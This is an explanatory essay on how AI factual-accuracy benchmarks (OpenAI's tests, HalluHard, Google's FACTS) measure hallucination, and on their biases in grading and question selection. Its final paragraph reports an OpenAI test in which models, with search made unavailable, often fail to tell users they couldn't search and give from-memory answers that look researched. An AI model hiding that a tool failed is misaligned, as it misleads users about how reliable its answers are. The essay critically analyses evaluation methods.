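OpenAI's own test found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims, while HalluHard found fault with 45.7% of the model's cited claims outside programming, even with search. Both figures could be accurate. Ordinary chats contain many easy claims that any model gets right, whereas HalluHard's questions require detail about specialised subjects, and the cited source must support all of it. OpenAI also used a language model with web access as its grader, and a grader that looks for incorrect claims will pass a true statement even if the cited source doesn't support it. OpenAI chose the prompts and the grading for a test of its own product, which is a reason to want outside tests too, but doesn't prove that its figure is wrong.

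OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measured how often a new response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, particularly at settings that allow very little reasoning. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually likely to produce hallucinations, so the error rates are much higher than in everyday use.

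The selection may also favour the newer model. If some of the flagged mistakes came from Sol, or from closely related models with the same weaknesses, the test includes questions chosen because Sol or models like it got them wrong. A new model could do better on those questions even if it made just as many errors as Sol elsewhere. The test also compares one model with another, and doesn't show how much of either model's accuracy comes from search.

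Google's FACTS suite seems closer to answering that, since one part tests what models know from memory and another tests them with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes that search tools help, but the two parts use different questions. A model may score higher on the search part because the tool helped or because the questions were easier, and the difference between the scores doesn't show which. Google's own model leads the ranking, according to the article. To reduce the risk of bias, Google's researchers keep some questions private and accept models from other companies.

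In another test, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally need a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and records how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage this behaviour, so the rates in ChatGPT should be lower. When a model doesn't say that it couldn't search, the user gets an answer from memory, with the error rate of a model without search, but has every reason to think the model looked it up.
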